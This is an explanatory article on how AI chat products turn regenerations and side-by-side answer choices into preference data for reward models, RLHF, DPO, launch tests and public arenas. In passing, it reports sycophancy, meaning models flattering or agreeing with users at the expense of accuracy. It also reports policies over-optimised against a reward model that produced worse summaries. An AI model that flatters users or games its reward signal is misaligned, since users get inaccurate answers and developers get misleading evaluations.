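# Regenerated answers and side-by-side choices as preference data for AI assistants

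## From a user's choice to a training signal

Preference data are records of which answer a person liked better when an AI model offered more than one. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT use them to teach language models how to answer, because for many questions nobody can write down a rule that separates a good answer from a mediocre one. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that professional workforces produce most of the preference data behind the popular models. Users of the products are another source.

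Two events in ordinary use can supply such a record. The first is a regeneration, in which a user presses a "try again" button to get another answer to the same prompt. The second is a side-by-side choice, in which the product occasionally shows two answers to one prompt together and the user picks the one they think is better. A developer can turn either event into a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

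### Two answers and a click

Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula that averages a column of sales figures and leaves out the zeros. The assistant shows two answers. Answer A explains in three friendly paragraphs why zeros lower an average, and recommends `=AVERAGE(B2:B50)`. Answer B is a single line, `=AVERAGEIF(B2:B50,"<>0")`. The user reads both, likes the explanation and clicks on A. But A is wrong, because AVERAGE skips empty cells but counts zeros. Whether or not the user later notices the mistake, the preference pair for this prompt records A as preferred and B as rejected.

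The record also doesn't include the reason for the choice, and it usually leaves out how strong the preference was. Some interfaces collect more detail. In early work at Anthropic, annotators rated their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each rating to which answer was preferred before training on it. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer need not be correct. It was only judged better than the other answer, and both can be wrong.

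Developers accept this because judging is much easier than writing. Someone who could never write a good poem about a goldfish can still say which of two is better. Where a computer can check the answer, developers can instead build pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. This would work for the spreadsheet question, given a test column, but not for a request for advice on a difficult letter to a landlord.

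### Turning many pairs into a score

A single click is of little use for training. The developer wants a way to judge answers nobody has compared yet, and usually uses a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score r. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer on top that produces the score.

To connect scores to clicks, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

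P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have the same score, the gap is 0 and each wins half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + e^(−1)) is about 1/1.37. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the gaps between scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. If the reward model starts out scoring the curt answer B one point above A, it gives the user's choice, A, a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Once A scores one point above B, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model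 learns whichever features of an answer tend to go with being chosen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on reward differences.

The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the reward model added 5 points to both spreadsheet answers, the probabilities would not change, so a high score is no evidence that an answer is good in any absolute sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons kept out of its training, and by what happens when someone uses it. It also warns that the comparisons do not determine the model's scores for kinds of text they do not cover.

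That 73% is also ambiguous. It could describe a hundred users who all lean slightly towards A, 73 who firmly want an explanation and 27 who firmly want one line, or a crowd in which many people click without much thought. The formula fits all three cases equally well. Lambert's lecture on the same material, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, lists what is compressed into the one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

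### Training the policy

The model that writes the answers is called the policy. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then the cycle repeats. A user's click on answer A therefore has a small influence on the answers other people get, even to unrelated questions.

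Developers don't let the policy chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as, so that training maximises

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the price of drifting, and the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it was trained on. A policy that wanders far enough will come across odd answers that score well for no good reason.

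Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can get to the same optimum without training a reward model at all. Their argument is short. For any given scores, mathematicians already knew the form of the policy that strikes the best balance in the expression above: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by e^(r/β), with a correction so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn that equation around and the score of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has made it, plus a correction term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses nothing but the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the correction term cancels. What is left is a loss that contains only the policy and its starting point. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B it reads:

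loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy writes A in reply to the prompt, and π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model does. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop with a single pass of supervised learning over the pairs, so training doesn't require generating new answers.

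Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, the value for a coin toss. With β at 0.1, reaching the 73% of the earlier example requires the policy to raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of about 22,000. The change per word is much smaller, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Over two hundred words, a rise of about 5% per word is enough.

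DPO does without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption and the same clicks, so a pair that misrepresents what the user wanted is just as misleading. Many developers use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over fifteen versions. Meta used DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes, and relied mainly on reinforcement learning against reward models.

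### Paid annotators and users

Early work on this method relied on people hired to compare outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. In an earlier project, the annotators' idea of a good summary had differed from the researchers', and the trained model had followed the annotators, so this time the team worked more closely with its annotators. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors were paid by the hour rather than by the summary, and they had onboarding, a shared chat room for questions and one-on-one video calls. The annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so perhaps there was little room for higher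 agreement.

Two years later the company applied the method to general instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For its training, annotators who had passed a screening test ranked several answers to prompts from customers. The annotators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI noted that these were the preferences of the annotators and of the researchers who wrote their instructions.

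Annotation of this kind is still expensive. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000, small by industry standards, under which a vendor delivers comparisons over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard a good part of the early batches. In return, the developer decides which prompts to send and what "better" means, and can check the work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, also covers methods for jointly choosing both the most informative comparison and the annotator best suited to judge it.

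Nobody has told the user who came for a spreadsheet formula how to judge answers, and the request to choose between two interrupts their work. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) take ChatGPT's side-by-side choices as their example. They write that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which may concern matters that no hired annotator knows anything about. But users have neither an incentive nor an obligation to judge carefully. Employers can check whether hired annotators are paying attention by including questions with known answers or asking the same question twice, but a company can't do this when users write the questions.

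Annotators do not necessarily give better data than users. An annotator told to test every formula would have picked B, but could not have known whether this user wanted to understand averages or just to send off a report. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study of Meta's assistant, that experts who follow predefined guidelines are poor substitutes for everyday users, whose goals and values differ from theirs. But there is also a reason to want someone other than the user to judge the answers. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, with inspiring the question of whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers. A person who does both, as the user of a product always does, may reward agreement with their own views. That would encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter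 the user at the expense of accuracy.

Nie and colleagues considered both users and annotators as sources and relied mainly on annotators, whose preference pairs supplied the main reward for Meta's characters. Signals from users, such as emoji reactions and whether the conversation continued, had only a secondary role because they stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. However, those signals were not side-by-side choices, and the characters were meant to entertain rather than serve as general assistants, so the conclusion may not apply to side-by-side choices made by an assistant's users.

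### Training, launching and ranking

If the two answers came from different versions of the model, the developer can use the click on answer A to help decide which version to release, as well as for training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "preferences in side by side comparisons" among the measurements the company takes when it tests a new model on a small number of users. The margins can be narrow. Before the public launch of Meta's characters, annotators compared each new version with the one before it, and the newer version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Even the largest of those wins corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of only 0.1. A slight preference for chattier answers, for example, could produce a margin of that size even if the model had not improved.

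The third use is to rank models publicly. On a site called an arena, visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and each vote counts towards the ranking. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which also lets visitors declare a tie. The scores are calculated in the same way as before, but for models instead of single answers.

In rankings, purely random clicks narrow the gap between two models' scores, but with enough votes the better model still comes out ahead. A bias that voters share does not average out, and it can rank the worse model higher. In training, the model also learns from that bias and produces more of whatever it favors.

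In practice, these uses overlap. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the RLHF training set of an earlier model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and that set includes part of a public release of 140,000 arena comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated that a developer can significantly raise a model's position on Chatbot Arena by training on the site's data. It also found that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon had privately tested many unreleased models there. When the same pool of votes is used to train a model, choose which version to submit and rank it, a high rank is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because whatever misled the voters affects every stage.

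### The choice and the considered preference

If the user had tried both formulas before clicking, they would surely have chosen B. The developer wants to know which answer the user would choose after trying both, but the click only records the choice made beforehand. How closely do preference pairs match what users would prefer on reflection, and what does a model learn from the difference?

It is easy to say what reflection would involve for the spreadsheet, but in other cases it is less clear that the user has a settled preference for the click to match. In the lecture on preferences, Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that choices and preferences differ, and notes that people's preferences drift over time, even during labelling, and depend on how the options are framed. A reader choosing between two poems about a goldfish may have no preference beyond what they felt at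 that moment. The gap between click and considered preference is easiest to measure when an answer can turn out to be false or fail in use.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models trained on their choices moved to the longest length allowed. Most of the improvement did not come from length, though. With length held equal, people's preference for the larger model's summaries over human-written ones fell only from 70% to 65%. But when OpenAI trained policies ever harder against the same reward model, annotators eventually judged the summaries to be worse, even though the reward model was built to predict their choices.

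## How products collect side-by-side choices

ChatGPT sometimes responds to an ordinary prompt by showing two answers side by side, though the user didn't ask for two, and asking "Which response do you prefer?" Much of the public detail about this screen comes from users who complained about it on OpenAI's community forum. Their posts describe particular versions of the product on particular devices and can't show how common any problem is, but they give some idea of why people choose one answer over the other.

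### From the prompt to the stored record

The company chooses which conversations include a comparison. According to Google's *Feedback*, the policy for AI Studio (a site for trying out Google's Gemini models), users "might occasionally" see two answers to a prompt. The policy gives no rule for when. ChatGPT users have seen comparisons while coding and in the middle of long conversations. One contributor to the forum thread *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"* had previously seen them only after giving an answer a thumbs-down, and was surprised when one appeared without it. If many comparisons follow a thumbs-down, they over-represent prompts that the model has just handled badly, and the results may not hold for ordinary prompts.

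The two answers can come from one model or from two. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model will usually write two different answers to the same prompt. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a ChatGPT screen where the answers came from two different test versions. The post *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* quotes a banner reading "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", which suggests that at least one answer came from a model that OpenAI had not yet fully released.

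Two answers from a single model make good training material, even though they can't help the company decide on a release. Lambert explains that preference data work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently. Such data are called on-policy. Choices made inside a product are almost automatically on-policy, as long as the developer uses them before the model changes much.

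To compare two answers, the user has to read both. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* (Young, 2025) reports that this was difficult on an iPad. The panes were so narrow that they cut off a few characters at each edge, and Young had to scroll sideways in both. When short of time, Young often skipped the question or picked an answer at random. Young also asked OpenAI to add a comment field where users could write that the two answers were too similar.

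Reading code may not be enough to judge it. The user who started the thread on incorrect design couldn't copy and test the code without first voting for it, because the whole box acted as a button. This may have been a bug, since another contributor could copy code normally in the same browser. After the vote, both answers stayed in the conversation, and the user could switch between them with small arrows. The person with the spreadsheet could therefore vote for the friendly answer A, paste in its formula, notice that the average still counts the zeros, and carry on from answer B. A would still be recorded as the winner unless OpenAI also takes the later switch into account.

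When a user votes in AI Studio, Google says it stores the conversation history (including any uploaded files), all the answers offered and the one the user preferred. It also records which model wrote the response and with what settings. A mode called Build Arena collects the same data for small applications that the models write, along with their code. Because the records include the model's name, Google could use one vote both to compare two models and to train a third.

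### What companies say they do with the choices

OpenAI has said that it uses side-by-side preferences in launch tests and "preference rates" to train the system that assigns prompts to models. It has not said that it trains ChatGPT's reward models on these choices.

OpenAI has come closest to explaining how it uses such feedback in its account of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. It said it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, but mentioned side-by-side choices only among the launch measurements. Later documents are vaguer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union's AI Act, confirms that the company collected training data from users of its other products and says that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. It doesn't mention votes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026),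 a report on the safety of an earlier model, describes another use of feedback, in which OpenAI tested new models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

OpenAI has probably trained on these side-by-side choices, though this is an inference. It has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are less convenient because each concerns only one answer, while a side-by-side choice is already in the form a reward model needs. But the company also has other sources of preference data. For the first ChatGPT, paid trainers talked to the chatbot and then ranked several alternative replies. Lambert writes that some applications train on their users' choices and others use them only to evaluate models.

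Google also does not say explicitly whether it trains models on side-by-side votes. Its stated purposes for AI Studio feedback in general include developing "machine learning technologies", which is broad enough to cover such training. Of the votes themselves, Google says only that they help it understand which outputs users find most helpful.

For the consumer Gemini app, which is a separate product, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes buttons for a good or bad response and an optional list of reasons, but no choice between two answers. Trained reviewers look at the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Anthropic's help pages for Claude also describe thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up does not make a preference pair because there is no second answer to reject, but Lambert notes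 that some training methods are designed for such one-sided ratings. Either company could still run side-by-side tests that its help pages don't mention. It is unclear whether xAI's Grok and Meta AI ask users to choose between answers.

### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, combined a fast model for most questions with a slower reasoning model for hard ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the technical and safety report published with the model, that it continuously trained the router on three signals: when users switched models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness.

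OpenAI did not define preference rates, which could come from side-by-side choices, from thumbs ratings or from both. If users asking for a translation pick the reasoning model's version over the fast model's only half the time, they see no benefit from the extra computation, and the router can learn to send translations to the fast model. But in the spreadsheet question, if the fast model writes the friendly answer with the wrong formula and most users click on it, preference rates would lead the router to send formula questions to the fast model as well. Of the three signals, measured correctness is the most likely to prevent this, but OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave to each.

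In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to the cheapest plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites a report in WIRED. These users got the fast model by default. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described a default that could move a difficult request to the reasoning model, with a setting to turn this off.

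That August, OpenAI let a single model give paying users both quick and considered answers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets them set the amount of thought, and a "Think" button for free users. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* directs Plus and Pro users on the web to choose the level by hand. Most people now make the choice that the router used to make, though ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically on the Business plan, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains. When OpenAI describes these later versions, it does not say what signals it uses to train the automatic switching, so the statement about preference rates applies only to GPT-5.

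### Opting out of training

On ChatGPT's personal plans, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn it off to keep later conversations out of training, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation around it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A version of that page on the company's main website, updated in March 2026, described the opt-out without mentioning this exception.

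OpenAI gives thumbs as its example of feedback and doesn't mention side-by-side choices. They probably count, since the banner on the comparison screen described the click as "giving feedback". If so, people could easily trigger the exception without meaning to. A thumbs-up is usually deliberate, but someone who has opted out may click one of two boxes just to get on with their work, and that would let OpenAI use everything they wrote earlier in the conversation.

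OpenAI says it does not use chats in Temporary Chat, a ChatGPT mode that keeps no history, to improve its models. Yet Young was shocked when a comparison appeared in a Temporary Chat about a father's Alzheimer's disease and end-of-life plans. OpenAI could have counted the choice towards a launch test without training on the text, but users cannot tell whether it did.

Other companies make similar exceptions. By default, Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations, but it may do so when someone presses a thumbs button, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It then stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's identity. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the buttons for everyone in it. Google asks AI Studio users not to give feedback on conversations that contain sensitive or confidential information,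 which is harder than it sounds because the earlier messages are submitted with the vote.

### Near-identical answers and two wrong ones

The user who started the forum thread *Stupid Feature* complained that the two answers in one ChatGPT comparison were practically the same, except that the first word of one had a capital letter. The user also complained that both answers were wrong in other comparisons, and resented having to name one as better. Lambert also describes the two answers in the ChatGPT screenshot as very close in content, so the first problem isn't limited to this user.

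Near-identical pairs are of little use for training. A reward model has to give two identical answers the same score, whichever one the user chose. If the answers differ only by a capital letter, the model can reduce its loss only by scoring capitalization. In a launch test, such pairs hide real differences between versions. If nine in ten comparisons are coin tosses because the answers are so alike, and the new version wins 60% of the rest, its overall win rate is only 51%.

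A choice between two wrong answers can still be informative if one is closer to the truth. But the record has no way to show that the user thinks both are bad. Training will make the less wrong answer more likely relative to the other, and the developer won't learn that the model failed on this prompt.

Some users just want to get rid of the question. The user who asked for an opt-out deleted the chat whenever a comparison appeared. Another, in *I like the way you had it before*, preferred an older design because clicking option 1 dismissed the boxes immediately. If the company assigns the two sides at random, these clicks split evenly between the versions in the long run, but if the new version were always on the left, it would get all of them.

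### The public arenas

The companies don't share their users' choices, so outsiders who want to see the prompts, answers and votes together have to use data from the arenas.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the design of Arena in *Chatbot Arena*. Visitors who don't want to pick either answer can press "tie" or "both are bad", which addresses both of the complaints on OpenAI's forum. Those who can't decide after the first answers can continue the conversation with both models until they prefer one. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. The team also filtered out conversations that contained a model or company name, since these might have identified the models.

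In its first nine months, up to January 2024, the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. It covered more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. With so many models, most random pairings would be uninformative, because everyone already knows which of the two is better. The team therefore chose pairs according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about the result. For a pair with n votes so far, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the gain from the next vote is proportional to

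1/√n − 1/√(n+1)

multiplied by how much the votes on that pair vary. At equal variation, a pair with 100 votes is about a thousand times as likely to come up next as a pair with 10,000. To stop the frequent pairs from dominating the ranking, the team divided the weight of each vote by the probability of showing that pair. A vote on a pair that appears five times as often as another counts a fifth as much.

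The French government runs its own arena, which *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its founders wanted more French text for training language models, because existing collections are overwhelmingly in English. By February 2026 the arena offered 104 models and had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with 89% of the data in French. The procedure resembles Arena's, except that visitors can react to individual messages as well as vote on the whole conversation, and after voting they see an estimate of the energy each model used.

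compar:IA requires no account and pays nobody. Visitors tick a box consenting to the reuse of their data, and the team publishes the conversations, votes and reactions under an open licence. Before publication a language model looks for personal information, and the team drops the whole conversation if it finds any, which removes about 5% of them. The licence has a significant limit, however. The answers of commercial models and some others are available for analysis but not for training, so part of the collection cannot legally become preference pairs for a new model.

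Arena votes are therefore the best public evidence on how people choose between answers, but the voters are in a different situation from ChatGPT users. They come to a site built for comparison, expect two answers, and don't know which models wrote them. They may also have made up the prompt to test the models. Conversations in the early Arena data averaged 1.3 turns, whereas the comparison that upset Young came in the middle of a long, personal exchange. Many compar:IA visitors are pupils and students. Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills course, where judging the answers is the exercise.

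An arena visitor probably has more patience for the comparison than a product user, who has more at stake in the answer. A product user who needs the average of a column will paste the formula into a spreadsheet a minute later and may find out that it is wrong, but only after voting. An arena visitor who made up the question may never find out. The two groups overlap, because arenas give free access to expensive models and some people use them as their everyday assistant. Chiang and colleagues counted on this to attract realistic prompts.

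## How a regeneration becomes a preference pair

A regeneration leaves the developer with a prompt and two answers, just as a side-by-side choice does, but the click on "Try again" shows only that the user wanted another answer, not which of the two they prefer. To get a preference pair, the developer has to ask the user, infer the preference from what they do next, or assume they prefer the new answer.

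### Ask, infer or assume

In 2023, ChatGPT displayed the question "Was this response better or worse?" after a regeneration, and one click was enough to label the pair. The question also appeared when there was nothing to compare. *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes often having to regenerate GPT-4 answers because of server problems. The first attempt had produced only an error message, so neither "better" nor "worse" made sense, and the post requests an "other" option with room for an explanation.

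*Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion* reports the same problem after network failures and points out that the question could refer to either the answer's speed or its content. After a failed attempt, speed is the only thing left to compare, so "better" may just mean that an answer arrived this time. The post assumes that OpenAI trained on the replies and warns that they would be biased. If OpenAI did use them, it could easily have removed the worst cases, because it could tell from its logs which attempts failed. The confusion between speed and content is harder to filter out, because a slow first answer produces no error.

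Inferring the winner requires a product that keeps both answers and lets the user continue from either. Scholarly's *Retrying with a Different Model*, a help page for a small AI product, says the version the user has selected becomes the context for the next message. A developer could count that as a vote for the selected version, although Scholarly doesn't mention doing so. The developer would get this vote for free, after the user has had time to read. However, the newest answer is already on the screen, so staying with it takes no effort, while going back to the old one takes a deliberate click. Returning to the old answer is therefore much better evidence of preference than staying with the new one. Some people also continue from an answer in order to complain about it.

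The simplest method is to assume that the new answer won, which turns every retry into a preference pair. The reasoning is that a satisfied user would not have retried. But the user clicks before seeing the new answer, so the click can only be evidence about the old one. Suppose the person with the spreadsheet first gets answer B, the correct one-line formula, and retries in the hope of an explanation. If the friendly answer A comes next, the developer records that A beat B before the user has read A.

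### When the old answer disappears

In 2026, many ChatGPT users lost the arrows for moving between versions of a message. *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows*, a forum thread from February, reports that the arrows disappeared on some accounts, although search still found text in the hidden versions. Several people had a paid account without the arrows and a free one with them. A user in *Support Can't Restore 1/2 Version Arrows* quoted OpenAI's support staff as calling this "expected behavior at this time", but a later reply reported that the arrows were back.

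In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, ZhurinovBeket wrote that the previous answer was gone after a retry, and a reply in the thread confirmed that "Try again" now replaced it. In August, according to *Urgent regression* (2026), the arrows appeared after a retry but could disappear when the user reloaded the page. Around September, a "version history" replaced the arrows. *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT* complained that another version now opened only in a new chat and that Temporary Chats had lost the feature altogether.

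OpenAI evidently still had the old answers for a time, since one user recovered them from a data export in August, so it could still form pairs. But a user who can't see the old answer has to compare the two from memory, which is hard with two pages of code. Continuing from the new answer also no longer indicates a preference, because the user can't continue from the old one. If a developer inferred winners from continuation, the new answers would win almost every time after such a redesign, even if the model stayed the same. While some accounts had arrows and others didn't, the same behaviour also meant different things on different accounts.

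The reply to ZhurinovBeket suggested typing "regenerate" as a new message so that the first answer stays visible. This helps the user but spoils the preference pair, because the second answer now responds to a different prompt, one that includes the first answer. GitLab's *Manual Retry for Duo Chat Responses*, a proposal to add a retry button to the software company's coding assistant, describes a related problem. When a developer types "try again", the model may take the words literally or drift away from the original request.

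### Why people retry

GitLab said users needed its regenerate button to recover from "off-base" answers. Users who lost ChatGPT's arrows described other uses, and in most of those uses a retry doesn't indicate that the first answer was bad.

| Reason for the retry | Where it comes up | What it implies about the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt failed | *Extend* | There may be no answer to judge |
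| The answer missed the point | GitLab | It is probably one of the model's worse answers |
| The user wants a different angle | Scholarly | It may be perfectly good |
| The user wants several drafts to choose from | ZhurinovBeket | Nothing, until the user picks one |
| The user wants to check the answer | A contributor to *Urgent regression* who regenerates several times "to make sure" | Nothing, and the user may hope that the second agrees with it |

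It is harder to find out how common each reason is. The nearest figures cover typed messages rather than clicks on a button. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users repeated the request without adding anything in 4.77% of messages, and tried again with a clarification, a correction or some other feedback in another 26.51%. So users added something new in about 85% of typed retries. The button doesn't let them do that, and people who know what they want changed probably type it instead. If so, those who press the button are more often people who can't say what is wrong or who just want to see another version.

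Jin and colleagues had a model revise the original answer based on the user's written feedback. Since the revision could still be worse, they discarded the pair if a reward model scored the revision below the original.

A repeated request can also mean that the user is making progress. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2027) studied Adobe Express, a design tool in which people can search a gallery of templates or ask an AI assistant. In August 2026, the reformulation rate was 44.4% in the assistant's chat and 33.1% in the gallery. Someone who rephrases a gallery search hasn't found a suitable template. According to the paper, a reformulation in the chat is mostly a request such as "make it bluer", from a user who has seen the design and wants to adjust it. This is a plausible interpretation for a design tool, but it is inferred from the fact that most chat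 prompts never triggered a template search, not from a count of the messages.

They also warn against using retries alone to judge the assistant's search component. The user may retry because the assistant made a poor design out of good templates, or may not retry because the model's answer hid a bad search. A confident wrong answer that the user never checks is especially hard to detect. The friendly spreadsheet answer is this kind of failure, so it would not lead to a retry.

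*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that collected training signals from a company's own senior software engineers. Here, by contrast, if an engineer restates a requirement in different words, the pipeline counts this as an implicit rejection of the assistant's previous work. This is consistent with the Adobe finding, because an engineer who has to repeat a requirement has been misunderstood, whereas a designer who asks for a bolder font has moved on to the next step. The pipeline can try to distinguish these cases because a language model classifies the engineer's message, but a click on "Try again" comes with no message to classify.

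### A 75% win rate against itself

Suppose users retry only because they dislike the first answer, which is the most favourable case for assuming that the new answer is better than the old. Suppose also that they judge quality perfectly and retry only when the first answer is worse than the median of the answers the model might have written to that prompt. The model then writes a second answer independently of the first. How often is the second one better?

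Half the time it lands in the better half, and then it certainly beats the first. The other half of the time it lands in the worse half as well, where either answer is equally likely to be better. The new answer therefore wins

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

of the comparisons. If quality scores are symmetric around their average, then "below the median" just means "below average", but the result holds for any distribution without ties. The model hasn't changed between the two answers. The new ones look better because users kept the good first answers and sent back only the poor ones. Statisticians know this as regression to the mean, and it also makes patients who see a doctor on their worst day seem to improve under any treatment.

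A developer who labels every new answer as the winner thus gets a quarter of the pairs wrong, even if no user clicks carelessly. All the errors are in pairs where both answers are poor, and the labels for those pairs are no better than chance. A reward model trained on this data can still learn to tell the better half of answers from the worse half. But it learns nothing about which of two poor answers is less bad, and the data include no pairs of good answers because nobody retried a good first answer.

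The figure of 75% depends on how demanding users are. If they retry only when the first answer is in the worst share q of possible answers, the new one wins with probability 1 − q/2. Users who retry only the worst tenth will find the new answer better 95% of the time. If people retry for reasons unrelated to quality, such as wanting variety, q is 1 and the new answer wins half the time. An equal mix of these users and users who follow the median rule gives 62.5%. The win rate of regenerated answers may therefore be better evidence about why people retry than about the model.

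This matters most when the second answer comes from a different model. Say a developer sends retries to a new version, and its answers beat the old version's 70% of the time. If users follow the median rule, the old version would have won 75% of the time against itself, so the new version is worse, even though 70% looks like a large improvement over the usual benchmark of 50%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a 75% win rate into a gap of 1.1 points, so the old version would appear to be 1.1 points better than itself.

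Asking "better or worse?" can correct the labels of individual pairs, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the new answers would still win 75% of the time even if every user replied truthfully. The developer could instead choose at random which version handles each retry and compare the two versions' win rates. A side-by-side choice also avoids the problem, provided the company shows it regardless of how the user liked an earlier answer.

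All of this follows from assumptions about users, not measurements. Real users don't know the median quality of the answers a model might write, and they react to their first impression. But the benchmark is still above 50% if users retry bad answers more often than good ones.

### The rule from web search

Search engines had a similar problem more than twenty years ago. They had enormous logs of clicks but few explicit judgements, and a click on the top result was weak evidence of relevance because people tend to click on whatever comes first. The computer scientist Thorsten Joachims proposed treating clicks as comparisons. If a user skips the first two results and clicks on the third, the third is probably more relevant than the two above it. The rule doesn't cover results further down, because the user may not have looked at them.

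Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, tested this. They first tracked the eye movements of 36 students who used Google to find the answers to ten questions. The students usually read the results from top to bottom. They looked at the first two almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. The researchers then recorded the searches of 16 more participants and had five judges order the pages by relevance, without seeing Google's ranking. The judges preferred the clicked page to the ones the user had skipped above it in 78.2% of cases. Two judges who assessed the same pages agreed with each other only a little more often, in 86.4% of cases.

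Radlinski and Joachims also compared results across searches, which is the closest parallel to a retry. Participants ran an average of 2.2 searches per question. If someone clicked on a page after a second search, the researchers assumed they would have preferred it to the results of the first. The judges confirmed this in 84.5% of cases when the user had clicked on nothing after the first search, but in only 68% when the user had clicked on something. Similarly, a retry may be weaker evidence when the person found the first answer partly useful.

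The researchers waited until the user clicked on a result from the second search before inferring a preference, whereas the "new beats old" assumption would treat the second search itself as a win for its results. An assistant's developer could similarly wait until the user stops retrying, then rank the last answer above all the earlier ones. Under the median rule this would produce no errors, because the user keeps going until an answer is in the better half, and that answer beats all the earlier ones. Real users also stop because they have given up, so the developer would want some sign that the user accepted the last answer, such as copying it. Another difference is that people can improve a search query, while "Try again" just draws another answer from the same model.

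The order of the results still affects clicks. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* presents FairPairs, which randomises the order of neighbouring results so that no result benefits from always being on top. A retry can't be randomised like this, because the user always sees the old answer first and has already decided to ask for another.

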